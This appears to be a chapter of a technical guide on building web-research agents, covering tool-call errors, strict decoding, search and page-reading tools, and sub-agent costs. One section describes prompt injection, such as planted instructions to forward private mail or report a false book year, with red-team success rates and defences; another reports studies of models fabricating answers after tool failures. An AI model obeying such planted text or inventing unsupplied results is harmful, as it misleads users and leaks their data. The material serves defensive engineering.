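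With the base prompt for the five books, the harness can catch both kinds of early ending by treating any output with neither a command nor the word "answer:" as unfinished. It then prompts the model to continue.

A format error does not always ruin a run. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) counted format errors (missing calls, unparseable calls, and calls with invalid tools or arguments) by a model trained to act in simulated environments. These errors occurred in 18 runs, and the model later returned to valid calls in all of them.

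### Strict mode

The surest way to prevent malformed calls is constrained decoding, which restricts the model's output so that it can't produce them. Anthropic released its version for Claude as a public beta on November 14, 2025, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). The API applies it when a developer adds `"strict": true` to a tool's definition.

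A model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software normally draws the next token from all of them. In strict mode, the software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. Then, for each token:

1. It works out from the text so far which tokens could still lead to valid output.
2. It sets the probability of all the others to zero.
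3. It scales up what remains so that the probabilities again add to 1, and draws the next token.

If *V* is the set of tokens still allowed and *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, the new probability of each *t* in *V* is *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), with the sum over all *u* in *V*.

Suppose that after writing `"max_results":` in the `search` call above, the model gives these invented probabilities to the next token: 0.5 to a quotation mark (to begin "five" as text), 0.1 to `null`, 0.3 to `5` and 0.1 to `10`. The schema requires an integer, which rules out the quotation mark and `null`. The probabilities of `5` and `10` become 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so the call contains a number.

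Anthropic's *Strict tool use* promises only that the tool's name will be real and that the arguments will fit the schema. The model can still pick the wrong tool or fill in the wrong arguments. A search for "Greek underworld" fits the schema as well as a search for the novel does. A `max_results` of 500 also fits, because the limit of 10 appears only in the argument's description. To enforce the limit, the developer would have to list the permitted numbers in the schema.

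A correctly formatted call can still be a misuse of the tool. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 12,000 calls for one set of prompts, and 11,978 of them could be parsed. Among the parsed calls kept for analysis, 10% were invalid on those prompts and 50% on another set. In Moonshot's test, every call from the host Groq fitted its schema, but Groq scored 69.5% for calling tools on the same requests as Moonshot's own service, below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable.

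Strict mode can also hide a missing argument that the harness would otherwise have caught. If `address` is required and the model has no address, it can't leave the argument out, so it has to make one up. For `open_url`, the harness should check that the address appeared in a search result or in the user's request.

### Forcing a call

Strict mode constrains the form of a tool call but doesn't require the model to make one, so the model can still answer from memory. Setting `tool_choice` to `any` forces the model to call some tool, and setting it to `tool` forces it to call a particular one. Anthropic explains that the API does this by writing the beginning of the model's reply, so that a call has to follow. The model therefore cannot explain or reason before the call.

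For the five books, a developer could force `search` on the first pass and then return `tool_choice` to its default, `auto`. If it were set to `any` on every pass, the agent would have to call a tool each time and could never write its answer. However, changing `tool_choice` between requests can invalidate the prompt cache.

Claude Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject forced calls. Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 still accept them. For the models that reject them, Anthropic recommends `auto` with strict mode and an instruction in the prompt to use the tool.

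### What to put in an error result

Suppose the agent has found the publisher's page for Katabasis in its search results, but calls `open_url` with an empty `input`. Without strict mode, the call reaches the harness, fails the schema check and gets this result:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_08",
  "is_error": true,
  "content": "open_url did not run: the required argument 'address' is missing. Call open_url again with an address from a search result."
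}
```

The context now holds the faulty call, the error and the search results, so the model can rewrite the call with the publisher's address on the next pass. Anthropic says Claude tries two or three corrections before it apologises to the user. If the same mistake keeps happening, the argument probably needs a fuller description.

A model that leaves out a required argument can often fix the call even when the error message says only "Operation failed.", because it can see its own faulty call and work out what to change. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) made one call fail in each of 168 scenarios and let five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, continue with different error texts. When a required field was missing, the models recovered 86% of the time after "Operation failed." and 88% after a message that stated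 the cause.

The wording matters much more when the cause lies outside the call:

| Error text | Recovery, expired login | Recovery, rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% |
| Cause only | 82% | 5% |
| Cause and a step written for human developers | 45% | 6% |
| Cause and the tool to call next | 84% | 88% |

The steps written for human developers came from real MCP servers. The expired-login message included a terminal command that the agents could not run. Most of the failed runs stopped there, although the agents had a login tool. GPT-6 Astra recovered 75% of the time when the message gave only the cause and 6% when it also gave the command. The rate-limit message was "Wait before retrying.", and the better version named the call to repeat. The repeated call always succeeded immediately in this test, so recovering from a real rate limit would be harder.

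A developer who connects to someone else's MCP server cannot rewrite its error messages, but can filter them. When Xu and Wu used GPT-6 Luna, a small model, to delete the advice from these messages and keep the cause, recovery from expired logins rose from 45% to 82%. This would not help with rate limits, where the cause alone did no better, so the harness has to add its own instruction for those errors.

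Smaller models need more help after a failed call. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested open models on errors that called for repeating the call, correcting it or stopping. After a temporary failure, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. The same five corrected a call with a fixable mistake in 2% to 80% of cases, even though the error named the value to change. Adding one sentence, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed", improved the next action in five of the six. Advice to retry is safe for a search but not for a payment, because a second call might repeat the payment.

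The position of the guidance also matters. Woo and colleagues got the most consistent results by leaving the failed call in the context and putting the guidance in a new user message after it. Some models did much worse when the failed call was deleted. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after an unrecoverable error 95% of the time with no intervention, 2% of the time when a note replaced the failed call, and 100% of the time when the note followed the failed call. Anthropic also advises developers to put their instructions after the tool result, because Claude is trained to be suspicious of instructions inside tool results.

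### "Nothing found" and "the search failed"

When a search for the novel Katabasis runs and finds nothing, the agent learns something about the query and perhaps about the book, but it learns nothing about either when the search times out. If the harness returns an empty list in both cases, the agent may report that no such novel exists.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured how often models answer dishonestly when a tool returns nothing usable. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for declining. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers under their standard prompt when the result had the status "error". The rate was 8.1% when the status was "ok" but the result was empty, and 45.3% when "[REDACTED]" replaced the value.

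*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar gap in six models on longer tasks. The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, and 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

Sethi and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt requiring the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `FAILED` before answering, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Kraishan added an instruction to check each result, but it had no effect on detection. The outcomes probably differed because most of the bad results in the first study were visibly unusable, while nothing in a wrong but plausible number shows the model that it is wrong.

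For the five books, the harness should return either "The search ran and found no results" or an error result with "The search timed out and did not finish", depending on which happened. Rule 3 of the base prompt needs the same distinction, because it has the agent report "not found" after three searches "fail". A better version is: "If three different searches run and find nothing, report 'not found'. If the search tool itself keeps failing, report 'search unavailable'."

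## Searching the web and reading pages

A search for Katabasis can return ten results, and the agent may need to read only one. According to Anthropic's documentation for its web fetch tool, an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens, a large documentation page 25,000 and a research paper in PDF 125,000. If a search tool returned the full text of ten average pages for each of the five books, it would add 5 × 10 × 2,500 = 125,000 tokens to the context, and the model would reprocess them at every later step. Most systems therefore provide two tools, as the base prompt above does. A search tool returns titles, addresses and excerpts, and a second tool reads one page.

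Some search tools return more or less than this. OpenAI lets developers set the amount of text from search results to low, medium or high. Its tool has a third action, `find_in_page`, which searches within a page, similar to one WebGPT had in 2021. Claude Code's search tool returns only titles and addresses, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, so the model must open a page to learn more.

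Excerpts help the model skip irrelevant pages, but they can mislead it. For example, The Book Thief came out in Australia in 2005 and in the United States in 2006. An excerpt from an American bookshop could give 2006 without mentioning the earlier edition. The base prompt requires the address of the page that gives each year, so the harness can check that the agent opened that page.

### How much of a page to return

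Any tool that reads web pages needs a limit for long ones. According to its documentation, Strands Agents' *strands.vended_tools.web_fetch.web_fetch* cuts the text at 50,000 characters by default and adds a marker. Without a marker, the model can't tell whether a page has no publication date or the date came after the cut.

The marker is more useful if it explains how to read on. When a file is too long, Claude Code's file-reading tool returns the first part with a "PARTIAL view" notice, which tells the model how much it received and how to get more with the arguments `offset` and `limit`. A reading tool for web pages can do the same. If `open_url` accepted an offset, its result for a long article on The Lord of the Rings could end like this (the numbers are invented):

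```
[Characters 1 to 50,000 of 132,000. To read on, call open_url
with the same address and offset 50000.]
```

Reading a page in order is slow if the fact is near the end. The coding assistant Crush instead saves large pages to a file. Its source code shows that the model then gets `grep`, which finds lines containing a given string, and `view`, which displays part of the file.

The model can also write a program that filters the text before any of it enters the context. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes adding this to its search and reading tools. The program runs the search itself, and the model sees only what the program prints. For Katabasis, it might look like this:

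```python
for page in search("Kuang Katabasis publication date"):
    for line in page.text.splitlines():
        if "publi" in line.lower() or "release" in line.lower():
            print(page.address, line)
```

This filter keeps only lines that contain "published", "publication" or "release". It drops a line such as "In shops from August 2025", and nothing in the model's input shows that the line existed.

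Filtering still raised scores in Anthropic's tests. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find online, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 45.3% to 61.6% and Sonnet 4.6 from 33.3% to 46.6%. Gains were smaller, about 7 points, on DeepsearchQA, where the agent has to find every item in a set. Filtering also cut input tokens by 24% on average. But when Anthropic weighted tokens by price, Sonnet 4.6 was cheaper to run while Opus 4.6 cost more, probably because of the code Opus had to write.

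### Having a small model read the page

Claude Code's reading tool, WebFetch, takes a URL and a question. It converts the page to Markdown, gives the page and the question to a small, fast model, and usually returns only that model's answer. Strands Agents does the same by default, using what it calls an analyst agent. This adds a few sentences to the main agent's context instead of thousands of tokens.

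Anthropic calls WebFetch "lossy by design", because what it returns depends on the question. If the main agent's question is when The Lord of the Rings came out, the small model may answer "1954" and leave out the volume from 1955. Asking for every volume and its date would get both years. Similarly, when the small model reports that the page doesn't mention something, the reason may be only that the question didn't cover it. The main agent never sees the page, so it can't detect either omission.

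Asking the small model for the exact sentence that supports its answer lets the harness check that the sentence appears in the page. For a short page with one date on it, returning the whole text is simpler and safer.

### When the model searches

According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts. Developers can use the system prompt to make Claude search more or less readily. By default, Claude would probably search only for Katabasis, and Rule 1 of the base prompt is meant to override that.

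Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how well models make this decision. They ran seven models on the same questions without a tool, with a compulsory tool call, and with the choice left to the model. If *s*₀(*x*) is the score on question *x* without the tool and *s*₁(*x*) the score with it, the utility of a call is

Δ(*x*) = *s*₁(*x*) − *s*₀(*x*).

The model needs the tool if *s*₀(*x*) is below an acceptable level. Even then, a call can be useless, because the search may find nothing. If calls used no resources, the best policy would be to call the tool exactly when Δ(*x*) is positive, but nobody can know whether it is before running the task both with and without the tool.

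In one of the six tasks, models could search Google while describing 500 entities taken from real chat logs. The table gives average scores out of 1 for four of the models and, in brackets, the share of questions on which each model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
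| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but gained nothing because it often searched on the wrong questions. When Wu and colleagues forced GPT-OSS-120B to search, 44% of its 350 weaker answers improved, but 32% of its 150 good answers got worse. A search can make a good answer worse by adding irrelevant or incorrect text to the context.

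A model's internal activations are a better guide than its behaviour to whether it needs the search tool. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict this need from the activations. When the classifier decided whether to search, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 0.72 to 0.76 and Mistral's from 0.70 to 0.79, though three of the other four open models lost 0.01. Predicting whether a search would help was much harder, because that also depends on what the search returns.

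*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a similar classifier achieved an AUROC above 0.9. This means that, given one question that needs a tool and one that doesn't, it scores the first higher more than 90% of the time. Developers need access to a model's internals to use such a classifier, so those who use a model through an API generally have to rely on the prompt.

Looking up The Hobbit is a wasted call under Wu and colleagues' measure if the model already has the right year. The measure covers only answer quality, but a search also gives the user a page to check the answer against. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, so looking up the four older books costs about four cents plus tokens.

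### Searching or checking a guess

An agent that searches may still be working mostly from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigated this on BrowseComp in three ways:

- Without any tools, models answered up to 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.
- In a version with a fixed library of documents, the researchers removed every document that supported the answer but left the search tool working. Six models averaged 26.1% without tools and only 6.2% with this search tool.
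- The researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries drew on the model's own reasoning and not on an earlier search result. When a search did return supporting evidence, models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. Models were told to make their best educated guess in the test without tools, but to avoid unsupported speculation in the standard search prompt. An agent that found no support and withheld its guess was following instructions but was marked wrong. The third result doesn't have this problem, although guessing a name and then checking it can be a sensible way to search.

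The researchers then built a new benchmark of 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, such as minor film releases and software vulnerabilities. People searching the web solved 31% of these questions and 30% of a sample from BrowseComp, so the two sets are about equally hard for people. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions.

With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the individual scores fell by 14 to 36. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the eleven, almost 17 points behind GLM 5.1, yet it beat GLM 5.1 on the new questions. A high BrowseComp score therefore partly reflects what a model has memorised.

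Of the five books, only Katabasis is likely to test the searching itself. One warning sign in the trace is a query containing a fact that neither the user nor an earlier result supplied. If the agent's first query is "The Book Thief 2006", the search engine will rank pages that mention 2006 higher, and the agent may take them as confirmation of the year.

### Rewriting a query and stopping

After a failed search, agents often only rephrase the query, as *LiveBrowseComp* also found. For example, changing "Katabasis release year" to "Katabasis publication date" will probably bring back the same pages about the Greek underworld. The `search` description in the base prompt therefore suggests adding the author's name or "novel".

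The prompt for Crush's web-reading agent also recommends keeping queries to three to six words, changing keywords when results are irrelevant, and running several narrow searches instead of one broad one. Its example of a bad query is "Python 3.12 new features performance improvements async changes", which it splits into three. An agent looking up five books should likewise search for each title separately.

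Anthropic estimates that a question about a single fact takes one to three searches, while comparisons and research on several subjects can take ten or more. Looking up the five books should therefore take roughly 5 to 15 searches. If the agent is on its eighth search for To Kill a Mockingbird, the developer should look at the trace.

An agent normally stops by writing an answer with no tool call, but some developers give it a tool for finishing instead. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on compressing agents' contexts, includes a research prompt that gives the model `search`, `open_page` and `finish` tools and has a verification phase. A call to `finish` is harder to confuse with a comment made halfway through the work than a plain-text answer is.

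If the agent doesn't stop, the harness has to stop it. In the LiveBrowseComp tests, after 250 steps or 256,000 tokens, the harness sent the model a message to give its final answer from the information gathered so far. The message didn't offer "not found" as an answer. That is fine in a benchmark that doesn't penalise guesses, but someone who wants correct dates is better off without guesses. For the five books, the message should tell the agent to mark any year it could not confirm.

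### When the web fails

When a search fails, Anthropic's API still returns HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, and puts the error inside the result. A harness that checks only the status will record the failed search as a success. A search that runs but matches nothing returns an empty list and no error.

The table combines the codes for Anthropic's search and reading tools with a sensible response to each.

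| Problem | Code or sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The site refuses the request or the page is gone | `url_not_accessible` | Open another result that may give the same fact |
| A domain filter or other restriction blocks the address | `url_not_allowed` | Use a permitted site and do not retry |
| The page opens but has almost no text | No error | Treat the page as unread and try another |
| The file is neither text nor PDF | `unsupported_content_type` | Look for the same information on a web page |
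| Too many requests in a short time | `too_many_requests` | Have the harness wait, then repeat the call |
| The search or reading allowance is used up | `max_uses_exceeded` | Answer from what is in the context and mark the gaps |
| The query is too long | `query_too_long` | Cut it to the title and author |
| The query or address is malformed | `invalid_tool_input` or `invalid_input` | Correct the argument |
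| The service has an internal fault | `unavailable` | Retry once or twice, then report "search unavailable" |
| The search finds nothing | An empty list | Rewrite the query |

Agents often get pages with almost no text because many sites use JavaScript to build their pages in the reader's browser. Anthropic's reading tool doesn't support such sites. Opening the same address again seldom helps. Claude Code keeps a copy of each response for 15 minutes, so a second attempt in that time returns the same text.

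Failed searches count against the `max_uses` limit, although Anthropic doesn't bill for them. If a developer allows five searches for the five books and one fails because the query is too long, four searches remain for five books. A limit of 15 leaves room for errors and rewritten queries.

Before version 2.1.212 of Claude Code, the error text from an overloaded API could reach the model as if it were search results or page text. When a session reaches its limit of 200 searches, which the main agent and its sub-agents share, Claude Code now returns a notice instead of an error, because an error would encourage the model to retry. The notice tells the model to continue with what it has.

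### Instructions hidden in pages

Anyone can publish a web page, so its text may be false or written to manipulate agents. In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads an instruction that someone has planted in content and follows it as if it came from the user. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward private messages. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email works on any vulnerable agent that summarises an inbox containing it, and a web page can likewise affect any agent that opens it.

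Models have trouble resisting malicious instructions in web pages because they receive the base prompt, the user's request and the page as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but nothing in the network guarantees that it will treat the page only as data. Some instructions in pages are also legitimate. If a page gives a new address for an article that has moved, the agent should probably go there.

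Delegation makes an injected claim harder to spot. Suppose a page about Katabasis contains hidden text telling AI systems to give the year as 2027. A sub-agent follows it and returns "Katabasis: 2027, confirmed by the publisher". The orchestrator never sees the page, and the claim looks like the correct answers from the other sub-agents. The orchestrator is more likely to catch the false year if each return message includes the page's address and the sentence that gives the year. Its base prompt should also state that return messages are information, not instructions.

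### Defences and how well they work

An agent that can compose its own web addresses could leak private information by including it in one, because whoever runs the site receives the requested address. One defence is to restrict which addresses the agent can open. Anthropic's reading tool opens only addresses that have appeared in the user's messages, in results from the developer's own tools, or in earlier search and reading results. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises against using the tool on untrusted content when sensitive data is present.

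Limiting the agent's tools reduces the damage a successful attack can do. An agent with only `search` and `open_url` can't follow an instruction to send an email. Crush's web-reading agent gets tools for searching and reading but none for editing files. Agents that can both read private data and take actions are the most exposed.

A developer can also separate the agent that reads pages from the one that acts. The small reading models in Claude Code and Strands Agents provide some of this separation, but an instruction can still pass through in the reader's answer. For the five books, the harness could block such instructions by accepting only a four-digit year and an address that appeared in the search results, although a false year could still get through.

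Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart from the rest of the prompt, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It has also developed FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent system, so that protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

Anthropic also uses classifiers outside the main model. In many of its products, probes check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In Claude Code's default mode, another classifier blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

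Recent Claude models resist most known attacks even without the probes. The security firm Gray Swan tested models on 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. According to the Anthropic system card, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. In the tool-use scenarios, which most resemble an agent that calls `search` and `open_url`, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0%.

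Results on a fixed set of attacks can become outdated quickly. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's test. The September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, reports 4.8% for the same model.

Attackers who can refine their methods do much better. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. These are the results for models with reasoning switched on:

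| Model | Scenarios breached, no probes | Scenarios breached, with probes | Successful attempts, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 0.09% |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks but worse on this test, so neither test alone is enough to choose a model. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they target, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

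The success rate of attacks also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios.

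OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Even at a success rate of 0.1%, attacks would compromise about one in every thousand agents that read a malicious page. Gray Swan's scenarios cover only harmful actions, such as leaking data or making payments. A page that gives the wrong year for Katabasis contains no instruction for a probe to detect, so the agent has to check the year against an independent source, such as a library catalogue.

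## Deciding whether to launch sub-agents

With the base prompt above, an agent can look up all five books itself or pass some of them to sub-agents through `call_subagent`. The choice affects how much text each model has to work through, how long the run takes and how much it costs.

### Reasons to delegate

According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, several agents consistently outperform one when irrelevant text is filling the context, when parts of the job can run at the same time, or when different parts need different tools or instructions.

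Anthropic illustrates the problem of irrelevant text with a customer-support agent that has to check an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens, which stay in the context during the diagnosis. A sub-agent could read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Anthropic considers this worthwhile when a subtask produces more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the rest of the job. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says sub-agents are useful mainly because they keep the main agent's context clear. He warns against splitting work among dozens of specialist sub-agents, since a coding agent can debug and review its own work if it has enough tokens left.

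One agent can run five searches in parallel without sub-agents by writing five `search` calls in a single output. Sub-agents help more when each part of the task takes several steps that depend on one another, as the search for Katabasis did, because five sub-agents can each work through their own steps at the same time.

Separate prompts help when instructions conflict. Anthropic's example is a support agent that should be patient and a code reviewer that should be critical. Dividing the tools between agents can also help when one agent has more than about 20, but Anthropic recommends trying tool search first because it solves the same problem without a second agent.

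Sub-agents can also run on a cheaper model than the orchestrator. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, varied the size of the sub-agents under an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters. They tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search. When the orchestrator reasoned before acting, the system scored 23.0% with sub-agents of 1.7 billion parameters and 23.6% with sub-agents of 32 billion. With reasoning switched off, the scores were 7.9% and 13.3%, so the small sub-agents nearly matched the large ones only when the orchestrator reasoned first.

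### Repeated work and lost facts

Sub-agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them each created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In web research, two sub-agents with overlapping tasks are likely to write similar queries and open the same top result.

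Facts also get lost between agents. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were split among them. After a discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents in each group were equals, whereas an orchestrator has more control over what it asks for, but it still can't use a fact that a sub-agent leaves out of its return message.

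### The token arithmetic

In principle, delegation can save tokens. Suppose a job requires 20 pages of 5,000 tokens each (invented figures), and the agent opens one page per step. After the first page the model processes 5,000 tokens, after the second 10,000, and so on, because it rereads its whole context each time. The total is

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 5,000 × 210 = 1,050,000 input tokens.

If five sub-agents read four pages each, the total is

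5 × 5,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 250,000 input tokens.

In general, one agent that reads *n* pages of *p* tokens each processes *pn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, and *k* agents that split the pages evenly among themselves process a total of *pn*(*n*/*k* + 1)/2. Base prompts hardly change the comparison, since the sub-agents together take the same 20 steps as the single agent. The orchestrator adds a few steps of its own, plus the task and return messages.

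Caching removes much of this advantage. If rereading cached text costs a tenth of the normal rate, as in the earlier example, the single agent's 100,000 new tokens and 950,000 reread tokens cost as much as 195,000 tokens at the normal rate. The five sub-agents also read 100,000 new tokens but reread only 150,000, for a total equivalent to 115,000.

| Who reads what | Input tokens | Full-price equivalent with caching |
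|---|---|---|
| One agent, 20 pages | 1,050,000 | 195,000 |
| Five sub-agents, 4 pages each | 250,000 | 115,000 |
| Five sub-agents, 7 pages each | 700,000 | 227,500 |

In the last row, each sub-agent reads seven pages instead of four, and delegation costs more than using a single agent. This can easily happen because each sub-agent decides when it has read enough and can't see which pages the others have opened.

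In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Anthropic attributes this to copying context into several agents, messages between agents, and summarising results for each hand-off. A sub-agent also can't reuse the orchestrator's cache if its context begins with different text. ZenML's *Engineering Reliable Multi-Agent LLM Systems by Starting Simple* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's advice, includes prompt caching among the costs of multi-agent designs. Anthropic also notes that sub-agents' requests in Claude Code count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation.

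### Anthropic's research system

The best-known argument for paying this price comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an article from June 2025 about Claude's Research feature. A run goes like this:

1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan to a separate memory, because the system truncates the context if it grows beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It launches sub-agents, each with its own research task. They search, judge the results, search again and return their findings.
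3. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to launch more sub-agents or change the plan.
4. Once it has enough, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the report to find the passage that supports each claim.

On an internal research test, Anthropic's multi-agent system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent. In one example, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company after another, and failed.

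The lead agent launches three to five sub-agents at once, and each sub-agent uses several tools in parallel. In passages that the programmer Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic says these two kinds of parallelism cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. But *Building multi-agent systems* warns that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent. Both can be true because the 90% figure compares parallel work with the same system working serially. A single agent reads less in total, so it can finish sooner.

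The 90.2% figure is harder to interpret because the two systems did not use the same number of tokens. In Anthropic's data, single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as single agents. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%.

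If token use matters that much, part of the 90.2% may come from the extra tokens and not from the division of labour. Anthropic itself credits most of the success of multi-agent systems to their using more tokens. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have had to let the single agent use as many tokens, for example by running it about four times and keeping the best answer, much as WebGPT did with its 64 answers.

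That can still be a good reason for a developer to use sub-agents. One agent with a 200,000-token window can't hold the pages about every board in the S&P 500's technology sector, so sub-agents may be a practical way to use a larger token budget. But the result doesn't show that delegation would help on a job that one agent can finish within its context.

### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, begin with a theoretical argument. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context that a single agent would have, and *M* the messages that agents in a multi-agent system pass on. If the agents write their messages from *C* alone, the messages can't contain any information about the answer that *C* lacks:

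*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. It follows that the lowest possible error rate with *C* is no higher than with *M*. An agent that has *C* could always write the same messages itself and then answer from those.

The argument has two gaps. The first, which Tran and Kiela discuss, is that real models don't make perfect use of a long context, so a model may do better with a good set of messages than with a context it handles badly. The second is that in web research, sub-agents open pages that a single agent might never have opened, so their messages can contain information that isn't in the single agent's context.

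For their experiment, Tran and Kiela used questions that require several linked facts, from two datasets called FRAMES and MuSiQue. They gave four models a fixed budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. One agent could use the whole budget, or a multi-agent system had to divide it. They tried five multi-agent designs. In the one closest to an orchestrator with sub-agents, a planner split the question into parts, workers answered them in parallel, and another call to the model combined the answers. In the strongest, two agents debated. These are the average scores across models and datasets:

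| Thinking budget | Single agent | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 tokens | 42.1% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, neither kind of system could reason usefully. With more, the single agent had the best average, though debate was close behind at 10,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, was an exception. With 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% on MuSiQue in a debate and 41.9% alone. Prompting the single agent to analyse the question for longer raised its score to 45.5%.

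The budgets were upper limits, and the single agents often used much less. On MuSiQue, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 217 and 286 when it worked alone and between 483 and 565 in a design where agents worked one after another. The averages varied with which of the two systems got the question right. The single agent did at least as well with about half the thinking tokens.

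Tran and Kiela also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 of these questions correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a chain of agents. The chain's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's, which sometimes turned up the answer. But the chain also drifted away from the question more often, and in 23 cases it found the right answer and then left it out of its final reply.

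Tran and Kiela damaged the text that Qwen3-30B received to test what happens when a model can't use its context well. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the chain of agents did better than the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't eliminate it, so a few useless search results in the context are a weak reason to delegate. However, no agent in these experiments had a search tool, so the results provide little evidence about how well sub-agents find pages.

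### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

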